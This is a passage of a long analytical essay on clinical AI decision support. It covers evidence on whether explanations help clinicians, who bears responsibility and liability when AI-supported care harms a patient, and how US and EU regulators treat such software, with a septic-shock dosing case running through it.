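In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomised hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see an AI's predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231), according to The Hospitalist. The participants read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

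Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that diagnostic accuracy was 4.4% above the baseline with a standard model and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3% with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, and adding explanations did not reverse the drop.

The explanations showed that the biased model was relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Low bone density suggests that a patient is old but doesn't explain why the patient is struggling to breathe. Even an explanation that reveals a bad reason may not help, because the clinician still has to notice the reason, recognise it as bad and discount the advice. The participants weren't specialists in reading images,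 so radiologists might have done better.

A 2024 experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists, compared two ways of explaining AI advice on chest radiographs. Each physician read eight radiographs with advice from a simulated AI, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the suspicious areas, while the others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's radiograph.

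| Physicians' diagnostic accuracy | Boxes | Example image |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| When the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Implied overall, with six right and two wrong | 75.5% | 70.5% |

Physicians who saw boxes clearly did better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, the difference was small and could be due to chance, but each physician saw only two cases with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the AI more readily and after less thought, whether or not it was right. So the boxes seem to have made the AI more persuasive without making its errors easier to spot. The AI alone was right in 75% of cases, about the same as the physicians who saw boxes. The experiment had no group without explanations, so both kinds might be better or worse than none.

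### What newer studies add

Later results are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with AI. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. The count combines different kinds of explanations and tasks, and small studies may have missed real effects, but it gives hospitals little reason to assume that adding an explanation will help.

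The review also found some studies in which explanations of incorrect advice lowered clinicians' trust. That is the desired effect, as long as explanations of correct advice don't also lower trust.

Highlighting may add little once the clinician has the AI's answer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, covers an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last increase was not statistically significant, and it might have come from another look at the scan, since the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence. The experiment was one of only eight studies in the review (15.7%) rated as having a low risk of bias.

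Different explanations can also expose different errors. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) studied radiologists using an AI that assigns a cancer stage based on how far the cancer has spread. Image highlighting let them check individual lesions but not how the AI used them to assign a stage. They trusted another explanation most because it resembled clinical reasoning. A more abstract explanation was hard to interpret, but it lowered their confidence when they detected errors in the AI's overall decision. A hospital that chose the explanation its doctors liked best might therefore miss more serious errors that a different explanation would expose.

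An explanation's mere presence may also be persuasive. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI advice influenced non-clinicians more when it came with an explanation, regardless of the explanation's quality. If clinicians respond similarly, a poor explanation could do more harm than none.

### What clinicians say they want

Clinicians often ask for explanations. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 acute care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Forty-five (79%) agreed that understanding an AI's outputs increases trust, and the same number agreed that relying too much on AI could harm patients. About 75% said they would trust AI for stable ward patients, but 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. In interviews, seven of 11 clinicians preferred recommendations with links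 to the evidence.

Clinicians don't generally want the full mathematics. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 10 AI experts and 11 Thai radiologists who used AI for chest X-rays every day. They mostly wanted to know why the AI had flagged something, how confident it was and where it tended to fail. One radiologist had learned which findings the AI often got wrong and checked those again. Knowing when to be suspicious may be more useful to her than a heatmap.

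These preferences matter because clinicians may not use a tool they distrust. But an explanation that increased trust in a biased model would make things worse.

Clinicians' opinions of explanations also don't reliably predict how they use them. In the sepsis simulation, physicians' usefulness ratings didn't correlate with how much they looked at each explanation. In the radiograph experiment, the kind of explanation affected accuracy but had no clear effect on how useful physicians found the advice. A hospital that relied on its doctors' opinions to choose between the boxes and the example images would probably have missed the difference in accuracy.

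### Helping the clinician reason instead

Another approach is to stop defending a single recommendation. In *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025) argue that most decision support gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their judgment, then adds explanations to justify those conclusions. They worry that this worsens two common diagnostic errors: sticking to a first impression, and settling on an answer before considering the necessary evidence. Their article makes an argument rather than reporting a trial, but both errors fit the septic patient's case, where the program suggests worsening shock and the resident looks no further.

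A program could instead show the evidence for and against several possibilities, rather than only listing them as conformal prediction does. This patient's pneumonia supports worsening shock. The sudden fall at an unchanged pump rate supports an interrupted drug supply, while the lack of any recorded interruption counts against it. But this takes longer to read, and the AI still decides which possibilities to include.

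*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* tested something similar for sepsis, using real cases from hospital records. The researchers first observed six intensive care teams. They then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while planning treatment for four patients, using an AI display for three of the patients. The displays combined eight kinds of cue, including unusual facts about the patient, predicted risks under different treatments, and what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

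One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. All the displays for him mentioned diuretics, which remove fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six physicians without AI considered them. Mentioning the drug could have this effect whatever else the display showed about it. The mention may have been a useful reminder, but a display that mentioned a harmful treatment might also have led physicians to consider it.

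Another display flagged a history of heart valve disease in a woman whose recent scan showed no current problem. Four of the five physicians who saw the flag looked for further evidence and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid, the opposite of what the AI would have suggested. It is encouraging that the flag prompted them to reason about the case without determining their conclusion. A list of the patient's most typical features, which resembles an ordinary feature explanation, had no observable influence.

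Some physicians also changed their minds after learning that few of their peers had chosen the same treatment. But common practice can be wrong, and some treatments are rare because few patients need them. The study examined how the cues affected reasoning, not whether they led to better treatment, so it can't show whether these designs help clinicians tell good advice from bad. Its groups were also very small.

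A third approach is to give clinicians outputs they can check quickly. This works best when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. If a program warns that a drug is unsafe for a patient's kidneys, it can link to that morning's kidney test, which the doctor can check in seconds. A norepinephrine dose is harder to check because the patient's record doesn't contain the right dose.

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested AICare, a design that clinicians can check, with 16 clinicians in kidney medicine and obstetrics. AICare shows how a patient's risk has changed over time and which factors influenced the prediction most. Clinicians can click on a factor to see the underlying results. A language model then summarises the findings and makes a recommendation.

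The clinicians reported a lower mental workload and more confidence in their diagnoses with AICare, but their accuracy was about the same as without it. A lower workload is valuable in itself, and 16 people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But if confidence rises while accuracy stays the same, clinicians could become less likely to ask for help. The study tested the display as a whole, so it can't show what the written summary contributed.

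Senior clinicians explored the data more actively and used it to challenge the AI's reasoning, which took slightly longer. Junior clinicians interacted with the display less and used it mainly to structure their own analysis. A hospital that relies on checkable outputs to protect less experienced staff may therefore need to teach those staff to open the links and question what they find.

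## Who is responsible when an AI-supported decision harms a patient?

Hospitals that give a clinician the last word over an AI usually expect the clinician to take responsibility for the result. The argument is that anyone who has authority over a decision and could have decided differently is responsible for it, and the clinician had that authority and could have refused the AI's advice. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes NHS guidance for England under which a healthcare professional must take the final decision and may be legally accountable for it even when an AI supported it.

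Suppose the septic patient's unit now lets the resident approve a norepinephrine dose without calling the consultant. The program recommends doubling the dose but doesn't show why, and the resident has two minutes to respond. The resident approves, and when the flow from the new syringe recovers, the patient gets an overdose that permanently damages their heart. The resident clearly had the authority to decide, but may not have been able to refuse in a sense that justifies blame.

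### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must have had some control over what happened, and must have known, or been in a position to know, what they were doing and what might result.

The resident could have pressed "reject", but had little control over whether the decision suited this patient. Suppose that among 100 patients who look like this on the screen, 90 have worsening shock and 10 have an interrupted infusion. A resident who can't tell them apart can double the dose for everyone, which endangers the 10, or refuse for everyone, which leaves the 90 undertreated. If the two harms are about equally bad, doubling is the better choice, even though it will injure some patients.

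The resident could have told the two groups apart by asking the nurse, which takes a few seconds. Ignorance excuses people less when they could easily have avoided it, so not knowing about the syringe is only a partial excuse. How strong an excuse it is depends on whether the resident had a reason to ask. If the unit had taught its staff that the program assumes an uninterrupted infusion, the resident should have checked. Without that training, the only clue was a sudden fall in pressure at a steady pump rate, which an experienced intensive care doctor might recognise but a junior one might not.

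So the resident is partly responsible, for failing to ask a question. That is a much narrower failing than the original argument suggests.

Showing the program's reasons would have increased both the resident's responsibility and the chance of a good decision. If the screen had shown "assumes uninterrupted drug supply, not confirmed", approving the dose without asking would have been hard to excuse. But a hospital could abuse this by displaying 20 assumptions that nobody can read in two minutes, so that the resident would be formally informed without actually knowing what the program had assumed.

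### Blame for the nearest person

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to take the blame. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the operator protects the technology's reputation.

One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, so cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It later came out that managers had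 ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects to treating those actions in isolation from the people who designed the control room and ran the plant. The resident, who acted on a screen that lacked the decisive fact, is in much the same position. However, Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents, so it shows how operators can end up being blamed but not how often this happens.

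Lawton and colleagues apply a similar idea to medicine. They warn that clinicians could become a "liability sink", absorbing legal liability for AI recommendations they can't fully understand. In their example, a program recommends starting insulin. The doctor may not know that the program is less accurate for some ethnic groups, and can only accept its recommendation or replace it with their own decision. Having the doctor decide first and then compare doesn't solve this, because the doctor faces the same dilemma whenever the two disagree.

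They also worry about the effect on clinicians. Doctors and nurses involved in a serious error can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Learning from the error helps some of them cope, but that is harder if nobody can explain why the AI went wrong. Lawton, who leads work on clinical AI at hospitals in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests.

Clinicians seem to expect the blame. Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) interviewed 40 staff at one NHS trust for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* and found that clinicians felt ultimately liable for outcomes while relying on AI. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors thought the clinician alone would be responsible for an adverse event involving AI. Another 48% included the clinician among those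 responsible, and nobody thought the developer alone would be responsible.

Lawton and colleagues predict that many clinicians will respond by switching the AI off, but the evidence for that is weaker. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, an evaluation of a program that prioritises chest X-rays in the NHS, found that some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first but soon became comfortable overriding it, partly because they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software didn't have. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's advice, while two thought AI could help them by documenting the reasons for a decision. These studies are small, and few participants have probably faced a lawsuit over AI.

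### The case for naming one clinician

If the doctor, the hospital and the developer can each blame the others, an injured patient may never get an explanation. Naming one clinician as responsible gives the patient someone to question and the clinician a reason to keep checking the AI. Patients seem to want this. One patient in *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of patients' views, thought it was always the doctor's job to check: "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool."

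The first benefit is real, but it doesn't require the clinician to be at fault. A hospital can make a doctor the patient's point of contact, with a duty to explain what happened and get answers from the developer, and still conclude that the main error was in the software.

The second benefit is plausible within limits. Fear of blame may make the resident ask about the syringe, but it can't help anyone check a calculation they can't access. And if clinicians are blamed more for wrongly overruling an AI than for wrongly following it, a worried clinician has a reason to follow it.

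### Meaningful human control

A different approach is to ask what kind of control would make it fair to hold someone responsible, and then to build the system so that someone has it. The term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a more precise meaning, with two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
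- Tracing: what the system does can be traced back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts their own responsibility for it.

The doubled dose fails the tracking condition because the program would have recommended 0.20 whether or not the infusion had been interrupted. The reason for giving norepinephrine is to keep blood flowing to the patient's organs, and an interruption changes which dose would do that. The doubled dose probably fails the tracing condition too, because the resident approved it without knowing about the program's assumption, and the developers who knew about the assumption may not have known how the unit changes its syringes.

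Human approval is therefore not enough for meaningful control, and it may not always be necessary. For example, nobody approves each step taken by the controller that can raise the dose by only 0.02 every five minutes. It might still meet both conditions if a senior doctor chose those limits, understood how the controller could fail and made sure it lowered the dose when the pressure recovered.

Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, apply meaningful human control to medicine and put more weight on the individual clinician. They argue that an AI can't be morally responsible, because it lacks the consciousness and moral understanding this requires. In their view, clinicians have three responsibilities that an AI can't take over. They must judge how general knowledge applies to this person, respond to the patient as someone who is suffering, and decide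 what should be done in light of the patient's values. They propose five requirements:

- clinical judgment comes first;
- nobody forces automation on clinicians;
- the AI's outputs are traceable and explainable;
- patients know about the AI's role;
- clinicians keep their authority.

They still consider it a failure of professional responsibility to refuse, without justification, to use an AI tool when good evidence shows that it reduces errors. They also recognise that agreement between an AI and a clinician can mislead, and cite an estimate that in 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, the AI confirms the clinician's wrong first assessment and the clinician accepts the confirmation uncritically.

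The argument that an AI can't be responsible is fairly convincing for current systems, but it doesn't follow that the clinician is responsible, because developers and hospital managers are moral agents too. Giving clinicians a duty to judge carefully also doesn't change the fact that the resident has only two minutes to do so. The five requirements are most useful as demands on the hospital, which can provide the time and information that the resident can't.

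### Matching responsibility to control

A fairer rule is to hold each party responsible for the decisions it controlled. Alawi Alsheikh-Ali, head of the Dubai Health Authority, expressed roughly this view to Gulf News. He said the physician is responsible when AI only assists, but a product defect shifts some liability to the developer. A hospital may also share liability if it lets staff use AI without proper vetting, monitoring or training.

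| | Decisions it controls | What went wrong for the septic patient |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What data the program requires, what it shows, when it asks for help, which failures the manual lists | The program could recommend a dose without confirming that the pump had run continuously |
| Hospital | Which program to buy, how to test it, who may approve a dose, staffing and training | A junior doctor had two minutes and no view of the reasons, and nothing ensured that interruptions were on record |
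| Clinicians | What to ask, what to look at, whether to act, what to write down | The nurse didn't record the syringe change, and the resident didn't ask about it |

The parties' shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%. If the developer should have required a pump check and the resident should have asked the nurse, each may be fully responsible for their own failure, and neither failure excuses the other. Compensation does have to be divided between them, because the patient receives one sum.

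Developers and hospitals make most of their decisions months before an accident, so those decisions are harder to see afterwards. The record shows who approved the dose and when, but probably not who decided against connecting the pumps. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, found that studies often mix up legal liability, the treating clinician's duties, the hospital's duty to govern its systems, and the vendor's obligations. In one study it covers, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed cases. A hospital can reduce this problem by writing down before installation who is responsible for each kind of failure.

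### Who has to pay?

Courts usually judge medical errors under negligence law. According to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026), patients in both the United States and Germany generally have to prove that the clinician owed them a duty of care, that the clinician breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. A breach means falling below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances with the knowledge and resources available. A bad outcome alone doesn't prove negligence. American juries decide between experts hired by each side, while German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

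An English case from before clinical AI shows how courts might treat a junior doctor who relies on advice. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the oxygen readings too low, so the baby received too much oxygen. The junior had asked a senior registrar to check the catheter, who missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the junior had met the standard of care by asking, but the registrar had been negligent. In 1988 the House of Lords ordered a retrial over causation, because several other conditions could also have damaged the baby's sight.

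Lawton and colleagues cite the case when they discuss treating an AI as a knowledgeable colleague. But unlike the registrar, an AI can't be negligent, so if a court excused the resident for relying on it, the patient would have to seek compensation elsewhere.

The hospital may be responsible. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong, but only after the court has found the employee at fault. This protects the resident's savings but not their reputation. A patient can also sue the hospital for its own negligence, for instance in training staff to use the program. Lawton and colleagues consider the claim against the clinician easier to establish because it requires less evidence and the link to the injury is more direct.

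The other possibility is product liability, which makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence. The English law dates from 1987 and suits AI badly. Software supplied without hardware appears not to count as a product. Courts assess whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so later updates and learning are irrelevant. Producers can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time. A doctor found liable can seek a contribution from the developer, but faces the same problems, and the contract may rule this out. Lawton and colleagues describe a proposal for clinicians and developers to pay into shared insurance instead.

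The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, fixes several of these problems. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes developers liable for defects caused by updates under their control. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or its link to the injury if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. Developers can still use the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, though countries can restrict it.

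EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Hospitals may therefore keep using software covered by the old rules for years. The directive does not apply in England and Wales, where Lawton and colleagues want similar reforms.

Under the new rules, the septic patient could argue that a dosing program is defective if it doesn't check for interrupted infusions. The developer would probably reply that the manual stated the assumption and the hospital ignored it. The patient could also sue the developer, but the resident could still face a negligence claim.

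It is hard to predict how courts will apply any of this to AI. Tacconelli and colleagues used a hypothetical case because there are too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Most malpractice claims settle privately out of court, and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*.

### How people assign blame in experiments

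Tacconelli and colleagues asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a malpractice case in which a patient with ovarian cancer suffered harm after chemotherapy. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

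| Doctor's decision | Dose given | American adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected nonstandard advice | Standard | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Accepted nonstandard advice | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.80 | about 6.1 |
| Rejected standard advice | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among the Americans, the AI's support added about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added about 0.3. A doctor who rejected the AI's advice to give the standard dose got neither increase. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that liability law doesn't necessarily discourage doctors from using AI, and may encourage them to follow its advice.

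They also overstate their result when they describe accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice as equivalent. Their test counted differences of less than half a standard deviation as equivalent, which is about 0.8 points for the Americans. But they interpret a smaller gap, the 0.71 points between accepting and rejecting standard advice, as important. The average ratings were also all above the midpoint of the scale, so none of the four decisions looked clearly unreasonable.

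Raising norepinephrine when blood pressure falls in septic shock is ordinary care. The table's bottom row would apply to a resident who refused the program's advice and turned out to be wrong.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which members of the public acted as jurors in cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality. They judged the radiologist more harshly if an AI had found the abnormality and the radiologist had disagreed. According to Penn State's account of the same study, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the AI had also missed the abnormality or if they knew the AI's error rates.

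If this carries over to real courts, it weakens the argument that personal liability keeps clinicians checking the AI's advice. Suppose a doctor whose decision harms a patient loses in court 75% of the time after overruling the AI and 50% of the time after following it. If the doctor thinks the AI has a 55% chance of being wrong, overruling it is better for the patient. But the doctor's chance of making an error and losing in court is about 34% after overruling the AI (0.45 × 0.75) and about 28% after following it (0.55 × 0.50). A doctor who cared only about liability would therefore follow advice that was probably wrong. These percentages are invented, but Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, sees the same incentive. He told Penn State that patients then have to go through unnecessary scans and tests.

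Telling jurors the AI's error rates probably helps because they otherwise hear only about one case in which the AI was right and the radiologist was wrong, and not about the false alarms that radiologists correctly dismissed. In PRAIM, about ten of every 11 safety-net alerts didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist would have a better defence if the hospital recorded its own false-alarm rate.

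Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how jurors assign blame. In a 2026 follow-up, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. The figure was 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the jurors were giving credit for a more careful process. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, told AJMC (2026) that reading scans twice takes longer but should reduce liability when a radiologist misses something. The study measured jurors' opinions, so it can't show whether reading twice also leads to fewer misses.

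People also hold hospitals responsible. In *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, 75% of respondents agreed that the hospital should be responsible for inaccurate results if it used AI without human supervision. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust* describes two experiments, published in 2026, on how the public reacts when a hospital injures a patient. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more likely to consider legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

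One of the experiments compared three ways of using AI. The AI could do the main task with limited oversight, it could produce a result for a physician to review, or the physician could combine its input with an independent assessment. Only the third, which involved the physician most, significantly reduced the blame on the hospital. Having a physician review the AI's result, as many hospitals do, did not significantly reduce it.

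The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. That is reasonable if the description is true. But a hospital that advertised collaboration while giving its resident two minutes to decide and no reasons for the AI's advice could escape some of the blame without making the patient any safer, and that blame might well fall on the resident.

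## What do regulators require of clinicians, hospitals and developers?

Regulators set duties before any patient is harmed, while liability law mostly matters afterward. In the United States, a developer can often keep its software outside medical device regulation by letting clinicians check the software's advice. The European Union requires transparency and human oversight for most AI medical devices, but those duties don't apply until August 2028.

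### The American exemption for advice that clinicians can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which include a good deal of software. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device, so its developers don't need FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, explains the four criteria. Exempt software must meet all of them:

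1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from equipment such as monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about it.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations" and not rely primarily on them.

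The fourth criterion makes transparency a condition of the exemption. FDA recommends that developers state what the software is for, which patients it suits and what data it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested it. The output for each patient should include the relevant facts and identify any "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values".

FDA gives examples of two programs that rank drugs using the results of clinical studies, one for cancer and one for depression. Neither is for urgent decisions. The cancer program does not count as a device because it identifies the full reports of its studies and the studies that best match the patient. The depression program identifies neither, so it is a device.

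The cancer example also shows that software for a high-risk task can qualify for the exemption, since a badly chosen chemotherapy drug can kill. But software that meets the criteria for the highest-risk class of devices can't qualify, and the health secretary can withdraw the exemption from a function that is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences.

The criterion concerns what the software is meant to enable, but clinicians may not use the information it gives them. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, explanations that exposed a biased model didn't restore the clinicians' accuracy. FDA partly anticipates this problem. It wants developers to put the most decision-relevant information first and avoid overload, and notes that some may need to test their software with users.

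### What changed in January 2026

The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers how the agency interprets the law.

The main change concerns software that recommends a single option. FDA's 2022 guidance in effect required a list of options, even when only one made sense. FDA still considers a specific output or directive to fail the third criterion. But it now intends not to enforce the device rules ("enforcement discretion") if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

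Law firms describe this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* says software that gives a single recommendation may be exempt. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* points out that FDA never said such software meets the third criterion, and that the agency could change its mind about enforcement. The wording of the guidance supports Greenberg Traurig's reading. Covington notes that FDA doesn't explain how developers should decide whether only one option is clinically appropriate.

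That gap could affect safety. The change is reasonable, since padding a list with bad options helps nobody. But a program may find only one option because it has misinterpreted the case. For the septic patient, a higher dose looks like the obvious response if the program has no record of the syringe change. A list that included "check for an interrupted infusion" would have been more useful than one confident answer.

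### Urgent decisions

FDA says software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice. The agency also cites automation bias, which it thinks is worse in urgent situations.

In 2022 FDA placed this restriction under the third criterion, and critics objected that the statute doesn't mention urgency in that criterion. FDA has now moved the discussion to the fourth, but Covington considers the overall approach unchanged. FDA doesn't define "time-critical" in the guidance. Cooley gives a response within 24 hours as an example, but in FDA's own example, 24 hours is the period in which the software predicts a heart attack or similar event, not the doctor's deadline to respond.

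Cooley also criticises FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with a single aerospace paper from 2004. That is weak support, but the trials with planted errors provide better evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians. There is less evidence that urgency makes this worse. In the trauma experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues, clinicians had 30 seconds to decide and were about as accurate with wrong recommendations as with right ones. FDA's position doesn't depend on urgency increasing automation bias, since nobody can assess a validation study in two minutes, even without that bias.

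The septic patient's dosing program fails all four criteria:

| Criterion | Why the program fails |
|---|---|
| No images, signals or patterns | It analyses a series of blood pressure readings from a monitor. |
| Medical information only | One blood pressure reading would count as medical information, but FDA treats repeated monitor readings as a pattern. |
| Supports a decision without directing it | It gives one specific dose, although a smaller increase or a check of the pump would also be reasonable. |
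| Basis open to independent review | The resident has two minutes and can't see the program's reasons. |

The program is therefore a device. Displaying its reasons wouldn't make it exempt, and using less frequent readings might not either. FDA also classifies software as a device if it analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration, or if it raises an alarm for sepsis. But a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt. The same patient could receive advice from both kinds of software on the same day.

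Excluding urgent decisions from the exemption makes sense because clinicians are least able to use transparency when they have no time to read. But device regulation mainly governs the product, so it doesn't give the resident more than two minutes or add a doctor to the night shift.

It is less clear how the criteria apply to language models. Covington notes that FDA promoted the revision as part of its work on AI, but that the agency didn't address how a medical chatbot for clinicians could meet the criteria.

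### The federal disclosure rule and its repeal

A separate American rule covers predictive tools that come with electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record systems, and 99% of hospitals reported having a certified one in 2024. Its rule requires developers to disclose "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply with certified systems. The agency calls these requirements an AI "model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). The disclosures include a tool's intended use, its training data and any external validation.

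ONC once urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" (*DSI Benefits for Clinicians*, 2024).

On 28 October 2026 the agency published a final rule, HTI-5, that repeals the requirement. It also repeals developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date, so the disclosure duty remains in force until then.

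ONC justified the repeal partly by citing developers' reports that most clinical users didn't engage with the disclosures. When it proposed the repeal, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the requirement, TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would now have to vet the AI themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026).

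The people who choose and test a hospital's software are the most likely to need a model card. They could use it to see whether anyone outside the company had tested a sepsis model, and on which patients. So even if doctors rarely open model cards during a shift, which is plausible, that is a weak argument for repealing the requirement. The argument also relies on reports from developers, who would save money from repeal.

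The repeal leaves some reasons to disclose. Developers who want FDA's exemption must still give clinicians much of the same information, but they largely judge their own compliance because FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale. Hospitals can also demand disclosure in their contracts, which is easier for a large hospital group than for a small rural hospital. A federal civil rights rule still forbids discrimination in the use of decision-support tools, and ONC had presented the disclosures as a way to help clinicians comply with that rule.

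### State laws on clinician review

Some states directly regulate how clinicians use AI. Under Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations must review the records it creates and tell patients that they use it. An Illinois law from the same year prohibits AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan AI generates. California's Senate Bill 1120, which applies to health insurers, prohibits AI from denying care as medically unnecessary and requires a physician or another qualified professional to make that decision.

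These laws specify who must review or decide, but they don't ensure a good review. If a state had required a clinician to approve every AI-recommended dose, the resident treating the septic patient would have complied by pressing "approve". The California rule is more likely to work as intended, because a reviewer deciding whether an insurer should pay usually has more than two minutes.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

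Under the EU's AI Act, medical AI is a "high-risk AI system" if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess the product. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. A developer can't avoid the category by making the software's advice easy to check.

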